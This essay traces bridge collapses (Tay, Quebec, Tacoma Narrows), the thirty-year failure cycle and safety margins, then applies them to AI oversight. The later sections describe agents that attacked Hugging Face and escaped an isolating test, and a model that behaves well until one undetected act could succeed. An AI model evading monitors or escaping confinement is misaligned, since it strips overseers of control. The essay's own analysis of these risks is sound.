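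Thomas Bouch, who designed the Tay bridge, could have got better advice. In 1869 he asked the chief inspector of railways whether he had to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. The inspector said no. *Court of Inquiry Findings* explains that Bouch later lengthened the spans, partly to save the cost of a pier. He allowed for a wind pressure of only 10 pounds per square foot, when French and American engineers were using 40 to 50. With Smeaton's coefficient for moving air:

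pressure = 0.005 × (speed in miles per hour)²

A pressure of ten pounds per square foot corresponds to a wind of about 45 miles per hour, or 55 with the Wrights' lower coefficient. The storm on the night of the collapse probably blew at 55 to 72 miles per hour. Bouch also thought the diagonal ties could bear 32.5 tons each, but according to *Wind Theory*, they failed at an average of 24.1 tons in tests on pieces from the wreck. *Wind Theory* concludes from a modern structural analysis that the wind was enough to destroy the bridge. The Open University's *Myths persist* disputes this and stresses how far the structure had already deteriorated. Either way, the inquiry had good reason to blame the design, the construction and the maintenance.

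The errors at Quebec were partly simple arithmetic. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, lengthened the main span, and nobody recalculated the bridge's weight until much of the steel was ready. One section was 30 per cent heavier than the designers had assumed. Cooper accepted the extra load, although he had already allowed higher stresses than past practice supported.

In August 1907 workers could see the result, as the bend in one of the main members grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in less than two weeks. Engineers argued over whether the member had already been bent when it reached the site. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the steel company's office in Pennsylvania to say that no more load should be added to the bridge. Managers there decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at about the time their meeting ended, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

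The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, killing a dog in an abandoned car but no people. Leon Moisseiff had designed a remarkably light deck, weighing under 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for New York's George Washington Bridge. His theory dealt with steady loads, and investigators agreed that the bridge could safely resist them. But in a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist 12 times a minute, which changed the airflow in a way that made the twisting grow. If each cycle adds 3 per cent to such a motion, it doubles in about two minutes.

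Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* gives the cause as "Limited knowledge". That is fair in that bridge engineers had no method for calculating this kind of motion, though aircraft engineers had published one for wings in 1935. But bridge builders had once known that wind was dangerous. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier collapses and concluded that it was the greatest threat to suspension bridges. He responded with heavy decks, stiffening trusses and extra cables (NASA, 2013), which later designers left out. Four months after the collapse, an engineering professor reviewed more than a century of wind failures and wrote that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten" (WSDOT, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*).

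### Thirty years apart

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker looked for a common pattern in these collapses. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) reports that they examined 143 accidents. They concluded that in each of the four famous cases, the designer had followed accepted practice but had unwittingly introduced a new kind of behaviour. An effect that had been unimportant in early bridges of the type grew as spans became longer or decks more slender, until it brought a bridge down. This conclusion is a little generous to Bouch and Cooper, whose methods were poor even by the standards of their time.

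Columns show how a small effect can become decisive. A short iron column fails when the load crushes it, but a long one bends sideways first:

buckling load = π² × stiffness × I ÷ length²

Here I measures how widely the metal spreads out from the column's centre. Suppose a column crushes at 100 tons and would buckle only at 400. Its designer can safely ignore buckling. If the column is made three times as long, it still crushes at 100 tons but buckles at about 44, so a rule that considers only crushing overstates its strength more than twofold.

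Sibly and Walker also noticed that the four collapses were 32, 28 and 33 years apart. Two steel box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, then collapsed during construction in 1970. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, so that designers would forget the limits of the method they were using. They rightly offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

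If the first and last dates stay fixed and the two between them fall at random, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is:

(1 − 3 × 28 ÷ 93)² ≈ 0.9 per cent

The even spacing of these four failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were many bridge failures to choose from. Ten failures contain 210 different sets of four, so even if their dates were random, about two sets should be as evenly spaced as this one. The regularity is somewhat more interesting because Sibly chose his cases for having extended an existing design, not for their dates. But other major collapses don't fit the pattern, including those at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, which killed about 92 people, and Point Pleasant, West Virginia, in 1967, which killed 46.

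Petroski's forecast is a better test of the thirty-year cycle. In the early 1990s he predicted a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. No completed bridge of that type collapsed. Two footbridges swayed alarmingly under pedestrians, one in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, and Petroski counted them as confirmation. They fit the idea of a neglected effect, since designers had ignored the sideways push of people walking, but they are poor evidence for the cycle because neither collapsed and neither was cable-stayed. Discover suggested that the 2007 collapse in Minneapolis was the missing failure, seven years late. Petroski disagreed because the cause was steel plates that were simply too thin.

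The four cases show that failures from stretching a proven design can happen repeatedly in a profession with good theory, and that the theory gives little protection when its users forget where it stops working. Four cases are too few to establish a thirty-year cycle or to show what share of failures have this cause.

### Extra steel in place of theory

The official inquiry into the Quebec Bridge collapse found that engineers didn't know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically, but could build one that was unquestionably safe by using much more metal. The replacement weighed two and a half times as much as the first bridge and still stands, although 13 workers died in an accident during its construction. After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, investigators also concluded that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that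 research would mainly make such bridges cheaper.

Engineers could therefore build safely before they had a theory, if somebody was willing to pay for a large margin. AI developers can add margins too, by giving a model fewer permissions, requiring human approval for its actions or releasing a weaker model, but it is hard to know how much margin is enough. Bridge engineers could at least compare the load on a member with the load that broke a similar one. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how much temptation or confusion an AI can withstand before it misbehaves.

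### When practice was enough

Where practice alone made a technology acceptably safe, people could usually see its failures and study many of them, society could survive each failure even when it killed many people, and the product changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Failures were visible | Badly canned meat, which smelled rotten | Botulism toxin, which has no smell |
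| Society survived them | Welded ships: about 970 cracked and 26 people died | None |
| Failures were frequent | Boilers: Marten had records of 1,046 explosions | Very large bridges |
| The product changed slowly | Railway axles | HMS *Captain*, an untried kind of warship |

These conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain, so they are a reasonable hypothesis rather than a law. If any past technology had failed the survival condition, nobody would be here to write its history. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the next technology will meet that condition.

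### How AI compares

Many failures of today's AI are visible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left transcripts that investigators could read. But a false figure that an AI hid in a company's accounts might be harder to recognise, like the arsenic in British beer. For months, doctors mistook the effects of that arsenic for those of alcohol. A developer can reply that monitors already detect some reasoning a model doesn't write down, and that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect. If a monitor has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each of 50 bad acts, and the chances are independent, the probability that it misses all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

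That reply works much less well for an AI that understands how people monitor it. It might behave properly until a single act could succeed, and then the same monitor would have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. Some researchers hope that weaker models will make clumsy attempts first, which would warn people. They may be right, but warnings only help if somebody acts on them. At Quebec, people measured the bend and then spent weeks arguing about its origin.

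Today's systems do better on survival. None of the July incidents is known to have injured anyone, and a model that misbehaves in an office can usually do only limited harm. But it is unclear how much control people will hand over. A mediocre system running a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one that drafts letters, so companies can keep failures small by limiting what they connect a system to.

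Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get only one attempt at building much more capable systems, because they wouldn't survive a failure. Their critics answer that abilities grow in steps, and that developers can confine each new model, watch it with older ones and widen its permissions gradually, so there would be many modest failures before a fatal one. This is reasonable if each step is small and the confinement holds. The July agents, however, got out of a test that was meant to isolate them. The single-attempt argument also doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. At some point a model becomes capable of a disaster that people couldn't reverse, and gradual progress doesn't reveal exactly when.

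Today's models often fail in minor ways, which gives developers far more data than bridge engineers ever had. Serious failures are still few, and developers would learn more from them if companies logged them systematically, as METR has urged. With much more capable systems, frequent disasters would be unacceptable, so developers would have to learn from near misses. That works when the near miss and the disaster have the same cause. For example, several suspension bridges had moved oddly in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell, so evidence of the problem already existed. Near misses would help less against an effect that appears only at a new scale, as Sibly and Walker's argument implies.

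AI clearly fails the last condition, because developers replace their models within months. By the time investigators understand a failure, customers may be using a different system. Lessons may still carry over from one model to the next, since companies reuse training methods and safeguards. AISI's replays of its July accident give that tentative support. More capable systems could make the problem worse by speeding up development, unless they speed up investigations as much.

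Of the four conditions, people can most directly control the pace of change. Congress capped steamboat pressure at 110 psi in 1852, long before anyone could predict when an old boiler would burst. Governments could similarly hold AI below some level of capability until researchers had studied the existing systems properly. Such a limit would be much harder to enforce. A boiler inspector could test for the legal pressure with a pump and a gauge, but AI regulators would first have to agree on what to measure and then persuade rival countries to accept the same limit.
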